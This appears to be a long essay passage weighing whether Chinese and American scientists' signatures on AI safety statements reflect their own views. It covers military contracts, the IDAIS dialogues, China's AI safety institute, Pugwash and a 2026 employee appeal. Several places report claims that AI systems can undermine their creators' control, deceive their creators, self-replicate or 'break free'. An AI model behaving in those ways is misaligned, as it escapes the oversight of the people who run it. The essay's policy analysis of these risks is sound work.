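Refusing the contract is easiest because she need not explain herself. Most people who ignore a public tender do so for ordinary reasons, such as paperwork or lack of time. But she gives up benefits such as money for students and perhaps favour with a university that wants closer ties to the defence industry. In a 2022 speech, the president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University praised the university's work on military-civil fusion. Dozens of leading universities have deepened their research partnerships with state arms manufacturers, according to The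 Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, so more of her colleagues may now have to make this choice.

Whether a researcher can refuse a military topic depends on her position. A senior professor with other grants can work on farm drones instead. A doctoral student usually works on what the supervisor has funding for, and an engineer at a state arms manufacturer who objects to weapons would have to change jobs. The Strategist's *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities* reports that a third of graduates from the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with long-standing military ties, go into the defence sector. Even from these universities, then, most graduates evidently find work elsewhere.

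Researchers may also not recognise work they would want to refuse. One of these universities, Northwestern Polytechnical University, won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Someone who writes a small part of it may never learn what the algorithm is for.

Like researchers in any country, the professor in Wuhan cannot stop the military from using her published work. Some Chinese AI developers also release open weights, the parameters of a trained model, which anyone can run or alter. The Chinese military has been buying tools that use DeepSeek's models, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies are the leading suppliers. DeepSeek's engineers did not have to agree to these sales or even know about them.

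A few Chinese developers have tried to forbid military use of their models through licences. The ChatGLM2-6B Model Team's licence bars using its language model "for any military, or illegal purposes", and the GLM-130B Model Team's licence for another model includes the same ban. THUDM's *chatglm-6b* (2023) identifies the publisher of this family of models as a research group at Tsinghua, the university that won seven of the military's AI contracts.

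The GLM-130B licence bans military use and makes no exception for China's own army, so formally these researchers refused something their government wants. But they may have wanted only to avoid trouble abroad, or a lawyer may have supplied the clause. The licence also forbids any act that may undermine China's national security, so its drafters could easily have had foreign armies in mind. A Tsinghua laboratory is also unlikely to sue the Chinese military for breach of licence. The professor in Wuhan could protect unpublished work better by keeping it to herself, but intelligence officers could still demand it.

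A Chinese researcher who succeeds in refusing military work may still gain nothing abroad by it. In May 2020 the Trump administration ordered officials to deny or cancel visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in military-civil fusion. After a congressional report in September 2024 on research ties with China's defence sector, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua. Both decisions affected whole institutions, including any researchers there who had refused military work.

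### Zhou Zhihua and the "killer robots" boycott

Chinese experts write about the military's problems with AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers, defence engineers and academics. But pointing out such problems is usually meant to help the military overcome them, and a researcher who opposed a weapon on principle would be taking a very different risk.

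Zhou Zhihua, an AI researcher at Nanjing University, came closer to refusing military work in 2018. A South Korean university, KAIST, had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, reportedly to develop autonomous weapons, and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, organised a boycott. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) has 57 signers. Zhou is the only one listed under China; two from Hong Kong and one from Taiwan are listed separately. The signers promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They also argued that scientists "can simply decide not to develop" such weapons.

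Zhou could keep this promise without anyone's help because it covered only his own dealings with KAIST. Future of Life Institute's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott KAIST* (2018) dates the announcement to 4 April and the end of the boycott to 9 April, so he had to keep it for only five days. KAIST had denied any intention of building such weapons, and Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* reports that the signers accepted its guarantees.

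On 13 April, four days after the boycott ended, Chinese diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation replied that it supported a ban on using the weapons, but not on developing or producing them (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*).

The letter that Zhou signed went further than his government did, because it opposed development. He signed before the Geneva statement, so he cannot have been repeating it. But in December 2016 China had already supported a binding agreement on the use of these weapons, so he could have guessed that a letter against them would cause little offence at home. China's state broadcaster, CGTN, even covered the boycott and quoted Walsh in *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing 'killer robots'*. The American signers were further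 from the position of their own government, which rejected any new treaty at the same Geneva meeting.

China's position also left its military a great deal of room to develop autonomous weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) examined the definition that Chinese diplomats had submitted a few days earlier. The definition covered only lethal weapons that act without any human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves abilities beyond what people expect. It would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off. On the day of the Geneva statement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

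Chinese diplomats have since remained cautious. In a working paper, China (2022) proposed that talks focus on autonomous platforms that carry lethal payloads. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China did not sign a non-binding declaration at a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, where participants agreed that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons.

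Zhou's signature is reasonable evidence that in 2018 a prominent Chinese academic could publicly oppose the development of autonomous weapons. It is much weaker evidence that he could have opposed their development in China, because he criticised only a foreign institution working with a foreign arms company. He would have needed far more courage to sign a letter to the president of Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, which has since won a contract to develop software for swarms of underwater vehicles.

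## Whose views do Chinese signatures on AI safety statements express?

The letter Zhou Zhihua signed in 2018 concerned a university in another country. Since 2023, other Chinese researchers have signed statements that affect China much more, because they call on every government with a large AI industry to regulate it. Many people have signed only once or twice, but a few have signed more often.

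Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies technology policy and advises the State Council. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy.

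They are all well connected. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter of praise, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Yao is as blunt at home as he is abroad. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said.

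### From Oxford to London

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Hongwei Qin of the AI company SenseTime, and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. The statement was easy to sign because it doesn't give anyone in particular anything to do.

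That October, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the British-born Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, to convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), near Oxford. Tsinghua University reported that more than 20 experts attended and that only some signed the resulting statement. Attendees evidently did not have to sign, but it is unclear whether any of those who didn't were Chinese.

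CHAI, Russell's research centre, published the text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of the 19 signers worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the government-backed Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI). The signers asked governments to register powerful models, including copies of open ones, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They said operators should immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

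The second dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024, with BAAI as co-host. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signers, 13 of whom worked in China. Besides Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng, they included three current or former heads of BAAI and Yang Yaodong, a safety researcher at Peking University. Four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. The thirteenth was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a centre at Tsinghua. She had spent a career presenting state positions to foreigners, so she is the hardest signer to think of as a private individual.

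The Beijing signers wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. They also ruled out systems that seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

In Venice that September, the signers described AI safety as a "global public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes their warning that loss of control or malicious use of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. They called for international bodies to handle AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how countries could check each other's claims. IDAIS lists 11 signers who worked in China, including Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI's chief scientist)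 and two researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, although Tsinghua University's *AI Safety Is a "Global Public Good"* (2024), an announcement in Chinese, reports that he attended the meeting.

At the dialogue's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, 15 of the 32 signers worked in China. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu signed again. Most of the other signers in China came from universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and companies, including Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun. Wei Kai and Hu Naying came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, which gave the list closer ties to the government. Neither Zeng nor anyone from BAAI signed. The signers wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for compulsory safety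 testing, and for red lines that an international body could help verify.

In October 2025 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a much more radical appeal from the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

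The London dialogue of April 2026 focused more narrowly on attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors using AI. The signers, whose statement appears in full in Tsinghua University's *Preventing Society-Wide Harm from AI-Enabled Attacks* (2026), expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a "legal compact", on thresholds at which a model would need testing before release and perhaps a delay. They also asked governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone build a pathogen.

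The London signers said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, so Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were calling on their own government by name. Their public university then advertised this in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Somebody had presumably also approved their trip to London. This is good evidence that they had permission to sign, but it does not show whether they could have signed something the university did not want to advertise.

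### The meeting with officials in Beijing

On the second day of the 2024 Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company executives. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement" and that discussion focused on the need for international cooperation.

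FAR.AI helped to organise the dialogue, so it had reason to report a warm reception, just as Topchiev had reason to tell the Soviet Academy that his delegation had handled the Western scientists well. It does not name the officials or explain what they liked. They may have welcomed the call for international cooperation without wanting to prohibit anything, or they may simply have been polite to the Turing Award winners present. Still, the Chinese signers were there when their government received the text, so at least in writing they were telling officials the same thing they told foreigners.

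After the Shanghai dialogue, the scientists again took their statement to senior officials. The city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous of the foreign signers, that week. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen described AI as a strategic priority for the city's development and talked of building a governance framework. Hinton had come to warn about deceptive machines, so the two men may have taken different points from the meeting.

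### Who has to act?

Nearly all the demands in these statements apply to governments and developers. A professor who signs a call for audits of AI companies won't be audited under it herself, so signing doesn't commit her to anything.

The demands do apply to signers who run AI companies. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, his company, Zhipu AI, joined the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to set risk thresholds and to act if a model reached them. No other Chinese company joined at the time, but MiniMax and 01.AI did in February 2025. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had been at the meeting with officials in Beijing. The dialogue may have helped to persuade Zhang and Lee, or their companies may just have wanted foreign customers and investors to trust them.

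Zeng chairs the research network AIR Net with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. In late 2025 they issued the network's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), a rare statement addressed to researchers themselves. They wrote that researchers should consider how AI ought not to be used, and should identify and report ethical risks promptly. But they listed no research that members would refuse to do, so a researcher could follow the whole statement and still build very dangerous systems.

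### In step with the government

Some of the demands were familiar to Chinese officials before IDAIS existed. In 2021 the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control at all times, in ethical norms written by an advisory body that Xue chaired. In 2023, before the Oxford statement, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". He also asked for risk warnings and ways to respond.

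The ambassador's speech appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official quotations. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it has an incentive to collect encouraging remarks. The remarks are real, though. The Oxford signers' demand for fast shutdown procedures was also close to what the ambassador had asked for.

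Governments then took up the subject. In November 2023 China joined the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's summary, the participating countries agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems of control. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) promotes developing AI while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

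Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. A later edition of MIRI's collection quotes him calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". A Chinese professor who warned in May 2023 of losing control of AI was ahead of most of her country's leaders. If she repeats the warning now, she is agreeing with the head of state, so a foreign listener learns much less about whether she reached that view herself.

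### Ahead of the government

Other demands went well beyond Chinese policy. China had just issued its first rules on generative AI when the Oxford signers asked for registration, independent audits and a third of research budgets to go to safety. Singer and colleagues say these rules required safety evaluations mainly to keep politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. Officials had also softened the draft rules to give development equal weight with safety.

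Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further still in October 2025, when they asked for a ban on superintelligence, which no official text described here proposes. Chinese leaders have talked of keeping AI under control while promoting it as a source of economic growth. The Shanghai conference is held partly to show off Chinese AI, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Premier Li Qiang opened it in July 2025. However, American laboratories probably had the most to lose from a ban on superintelligence in 2025. A government that thought so could let two professors ask for one without worrying much about its own companies.

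The London statement is harder to explain this way. Its signers thought delays were particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. Many of the leading developers of open models, including DeepSeek, are Chinese. Fu Ying, a former vice minister, had publicly defended open models in February 2025 against Bengio's warning that publishing increasingly powerful ones could be catastrophic. By signing in London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took a position closer to Bengio's than to Fu's, on an issue that could cost Chinese companies money. Nothing else they have signed is better evidence that they were doing more than repeating their government.

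The wording of the Oxford and London statements also suggests some independence, because they contain hardly any of the stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy. By contrast, an initiative for AI researchers that China Daily reported in 2026 includes a call to respect differences in countries' "social systems and development paths", which is one of those phrases. The wording of the Oxford and London statements may, however, reflect a compromise with Western co-authors rather than the Chinese signers' own preferences.

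### What the statements leave out

The Oxford and London statements do not mention censorship, state surveillance or military use of AI. The London statement covers only attacks by non-state actors, which excludes hackers employed by any government. Its English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the footnote in the official Chinese translation defines them as those acting without government authorisation. A private hacker on contract to a ministry would therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

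Haste is a likelier explanation for this than censorship, because the translation also turns "trillions of dollars" into hundreds of billions and "millions of lives" into tens of millions. The omissions do not show who insisted on them, either. American and British intelligence services use hackers too, so Western signers may have been just as happy to avoid the subject.

### How China got an AI safety institute

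In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study the safety of advanced AI. A Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to reconstruct how CnAISDA came about.

Nobody in China seemed to be planning such an institute until a BAAI conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to remarks by Max Tegmark, the American president of the Future of Life Institute. The next month the party leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites as if they already were. In September Zeng showed a slide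 at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is almost identical to CnAISDA's Chinese name.

The winner was CnAISDA, a coalition of Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other bodies, which uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted its launch alongside an AI summit in Paris. Fu announced there that it was China's equivalent of the foreign safety institutes, and wrote that it had government support. The people who had signed IDAIS statements now spoke for a semi-official body.

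Some of their language also appears in CnAISDA's launch document. The Chinese version of the Venice statement says, in effect, that positive steps by the international community show that cooperation on AI safety is possible even amid geopolitical tension. The launch document has a sentence with the same structure and many of the same words, but it says countries now want to cooperate on AI "development" as well as safety. The drafters probably reworked the Venice text to add development, which is what the government cares about most.

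This history can support the view that the scientists influenced the state. They were worried about catastrophic risks from the late 2010s, years before the leadership mentioned them, and kept raising these concerns at home and abroad until a government-backed body adopted them. France and India announced their own safety institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might escape human control. CnAISDA could also have left this out, but its founders called for warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence. Two months later the Politburo was discussing monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the group may be influencing the leadership. But the ambassador had used similar language in 2023, so the Politburo may not have taken it from CnAISDA.

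It is also possible that the government wanted a seat at meetings of foreign safety institutes and found it convenient to have the scientists fill it. CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it apparently had no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test Chinese models. The British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the party's support came largely from its wish to take part in global discussions.

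The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The government gave CnAISDA very little power. The scientists seem to have had more say over what it would discuss, and they chose a subject on which some other countries had gone quiet. This arrangement gave them a platform without requiring them to abandon their views. The government got respected representatives and did not have to regulate anyone. If officials wanted CnAISDA to stop discussing existential risk, the signers would be in a much weaker position, because they have no separate budget or legal powers.

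In July 2025 CnAISDA ran a session on safety at the Shanghai conference, where CAICT and its partners released new commitments for Chinese AI companies. Wang (2025) explains in *China AI Safety Commitments Framework Released*, an article in Chinese, that these extended an industry pledge of December 2024 by adding international cooperation and risks from frontier AI. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed the original pledge. The head of a centre under China's main economic planning agency spoke at the session, which slightly supports a guess by Singer and colleagues that this agency had backed CnAISDA. The commitments are voluntary, so companies can still put a dangerous model on the market without breaking a law.

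### The scientists who condemned He Jiankui

In late November 2018, the world learned that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. On 26 November, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement on the social media site Weibo. They called the experiment crazy and its ethical review a sham, and urged the authorities to investigate and to pass stricter laws.

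The National Health Commission ordered an investigation on the same day as the scientists' statement. This was the first official order, so it is hard to argue either that the scientists pushed the government into acting or that they waited for its signal. On 29 November the science ministry demanded that those involved stop their work, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison.

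They probably took some risk. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, had published an article on its website that day praising the births as a breakthrough, before taking it down. A scientist who signed that morning could not have been sure which view would win. But national guidelines had prohibited this kind of experiment since 2003, so the signers' position matched the government's own rules. They also had a professional interest in condemning He, and complained that he had badly damaged the reputation of Chinese science.

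Like the AI signers, the biologists asked the authorities to act and promised little themselves. But they publicly accused their Chinese colleague He Jiankui by name, and criticised the oversight that should have stopped him. The IDAIS signers have kept to general rules, and neither their Oxford nor their London statement accuses a Chinese company or laboratory of anything. Perhaps they would if a Chinese developer did something equally flagrant. An AI researcher might find such an accusation harder to make than the biologists did, because a reckless laboratory could be doing work that the government wanted.

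## How independent are scientists in democracies?

Victor Weisskopf thought that Western scientists at Pugwash were free to speak for themselves. They were freer than the Soviet delegates, but American officials also cared about what they said and whom they met. AI researchers in the United States now also have to consider how their employers will react. Pressure on signers is therefore a reason to consider how much to discount American signatures as well as Chinese ones.

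### Washington and the American Pugwash group

American delegates reported to their government too. The historian Paul Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, writes that Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology returned from the second conference in 1958 and went straight to President Eisenhower and his science advisers to tell them that a nuclear test ban would not endanger the United States. After the 1960 Moscow conference he briefed the State Department, and he soon became President Kennedy's science adviser. Some delegates stayed close to the White House because it made foreign colleagues take them more seriously, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

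Any Soviet delegate who assumed Wiesner would repeat their conversations in Washington was therefore right. But the Soviet delegates arrived with written directives, while Wiesner seems to have used his access to argue for a policy he favoured.

Officials tried to influence the discussions. Before the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views there. The British embassy replied that American officials were "very relaxed", but hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for less controversial subjects. The scientists continued to discuss disarmament, and at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia the next year, a working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force.

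Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, sent the conference papers to the State Department as usual. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior expert on the Soviet Union, replied that the conference had been a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies" and that he doubted the value of the whole exercise. Feld thought this unfair. A Soviet group leader who brought home a unanimous attack on Soviet weapons plans would probably have faced more serious consequences.

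The State Department had more power over scientists who advised the government. In the early 1960s, Evangelista and colleagues note, it barred members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board from using Pugwash to hold separate talks with Soviet colleagues. An adviser could escape the ban by leaving the board, but he would lose some of the access that made him worth talking to.

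Congress was more openly hostile. In 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd, published a staff report that described the conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. According to Rubinson, Dodd's only evidence was favourable articles in left-wing publications. The report did little damage at first, but conservative senators revived its accusations during the 1963 hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

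President Johnson was more nervous than Kennedy had been. In September 1964, two months before an election, Wiesner and Paul Doty asked for a presidential greeting to the Karlovy Vary conference, like those sent to earlier conferences. The White House refused after a State Department official warned that a greeting might hurt Johnson because of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

The US government also restricted scientists' travel. In 1952 the State Department refused a passport to Linus Pauling, an American chemist and peace campaigner who wanted to attend a scientific meeting in London. He received one in 1954, in time to collect his Nobel Prize in chemistry. Foreign scientists also had trouble getting in. In 1958 American officials delayed a visa for the French scientist Michel Magat until it was too late for him to attend a radiation conference in Vermont. He suspected the reason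 was the "pacifist activities" for which they had refused him a visa in 1952.

American officials who used a chemist's politics to decide whether he could go to London resembled Chinese officials who decide which AI researchers may go abroad. But in 1958, in a case brought by the artist Rockwell Kent, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never authorised the State Department to refuse passports because of applicants' political beliefs. The ruling came six years too late for Pauling's trip to London, but it limited what officials could do to later applicants.

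American scientists could also oppose a war their government was fighting. In a 1968 Pugwash report, Doty criticised both superpowers, writing "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia." The conference in Nice called for a complete American withdrawal from Vietnam. By then the American group had lost much of its influence in Washington, partly because Johnson resented scientists who advised him on foreign policy, but Doty kept his professorship at Harvard.

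### What an employer can forbid

The hypothetical researcher in Shanghai, who found a way to make an AI model much better at breaking into computer networks, would have different problems in San Francisco. Her employer would own the method, and her contract would probably forbid her to describe it to outsiders. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. The signatories also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

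The letter itself shows that employees could complain in general terms. As under Chinese secrecy law, the risk comes from giving specifics. An American who described her employer's training method could lose her job or be sued, while a researcher in Shanghai who did the same could go to prison.

American law might also stop her from warning colleagues abroad. If the method were a controlled technology, explaining it to a foreigner would generally count as an export, even if both people were in California. But export rules generally do not cover published information, so she could be in more trouble for emailing the method to one trusted colleague in London than for posting it online. The rules could therefore discourage the more limited disclosure. If she worked on classified projects, she could not share the method either way.

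Government contracts give an AI engineer's employer a reason to cooperate with officials. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. Two months later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that large technology companies were proposing ways to keep receiving federal contracts. An engineer outside those talks cannot know whether the measures would help her keep a pledge of research restraint.

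Government scientists have even less distance from the White House. CAISSI, the American centre for AI safety, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A Chinese visitor might reasonably ask whether these officials speak for themselves, as Americans ask about the scientists at CnAISDA, China's semi-official institute.

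### Google and the Pentagon

In April 2018, the same month Zhou Zhihua joined the KAIST boycott, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons.

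In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after employees protested. The protesters had changed its policy but could not make the change permanent. Khrushchev abandoned his halt to nuclear tests much more quickly, and his scientists, unlike Google's employees, could not have organised a public protest or taken their skills to a competitor.

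More recently, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees accused the Department of War (the Pentagon) of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic had rejected a deal with the department and that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept it. The signers thought officials were exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. A professor in Wuhan who turns down an army contract also faces the risk that someone else will accept it.

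### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint appeal to the American government (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing everyone down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

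The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total soon reached 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list, which has 533 entries from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, were anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, while others may just have wanted to avoid attention.

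Signing the open letter was evidently optional. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Most Anthropic employees had therefore not signed, although their chief executive had. He also notes that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

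OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the appeal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the appeal's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers were therefore not simply employees confronting their bosses. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording played down the danger of extinction. In reply, thezvi said the vagueness was deliberate and let more people sign, which is probably true of most joint statements.

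Some signers added comments that their employers would have been unlikely to write. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophic risks more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, however, wanted the United States to keep its lead while it looked for a way to slow down, a position an American official could comfortably have taken.

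The first day's list includes no Chinese companies as employers, even for anonymous signers. This is weak evidence about what Chinese engineers think, because the appeal was to the American government. An engineer at DeepSeek who signed it would have been asking a rival power to help control her industry. A letter to the Chinese government from hundreds of engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba would be a fairer comparison. The IDAIS signers who work at companies have mostly been founders and senior scientists.

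### The government's answer

Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. In September Amodei called on companies to agree to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, complained of a "sick" conspiracy against AI, and said the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over these companies, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*.

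About two weeks later, Amodei had lunch with Trump at the White House. That day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, The Korea Times, 2026). The United States had just agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, which was much less than the signers had asked for. But Trump said he had not wanted to do anything, because America was ahead.

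Other politicians took the researchers' side, whereas Chinese researchers who disagree with the party leadership have no opposition party to turn to. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to work together on pacing and said that doing so was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Democrats in Congress were also pressing for a stronger response, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*.

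### A difference of degree or of kind?

Outside influences shape scientists' beliefs in democracies as well as in authoritarian states, and the difference is one of degree. An American AI engineer may own shares whose value depends on her company's success, and may have persuaded herself that her company is the responsible one. Companies also choose whom to hire, much as a ministry chooses whom to send to a conference. Her opinion and that of a Chinese professor can both still be sincere.

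The difference in authorship is also one of degree. Most signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had not written it, and at least one employer contributed to the text. But signatories could publish their own reasons beside their names, including reasons that embarrassed the employer. The 198 Soviet scientists who signed a statement on the party's orders in 1957 had no comparable opportunity.

Democracies and authoritarian states differ fundamentally in what scientists need permission to do. An American researcher can oppose the president's policy in a newspaper, resign, join a competitor or move abroad without asking the government. If officials try to punish her, she can go to court. She may lose her income or influence, and a foreign colleague whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country. But the government does not banish her to a closed city, as the Soviet government did to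 Sakharov. This freedom is not guaranteed to last, and Pauling had less of it in 1952 than American scientists have now.

The two sides are most alike in how little control individual scientists have over the research. An engineer in San Francisco can refuse to work on a dangerous model, but her company keeps the model and can give the job to someone else. The company has more power, since it can turn down a government contract or challenge an order in court. But companies may need the government's help to slow down together, because an agreement between rivals to do so may break antitrust law. Amodei asked for a limited exemption for this reason. A Chinese official could reasonably take the 1,134 signatures as a sign that many American researchers want the option of slowing down, but would be unwise to count on their being able to do it.

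## How can an outsider tell conviction from instruction?

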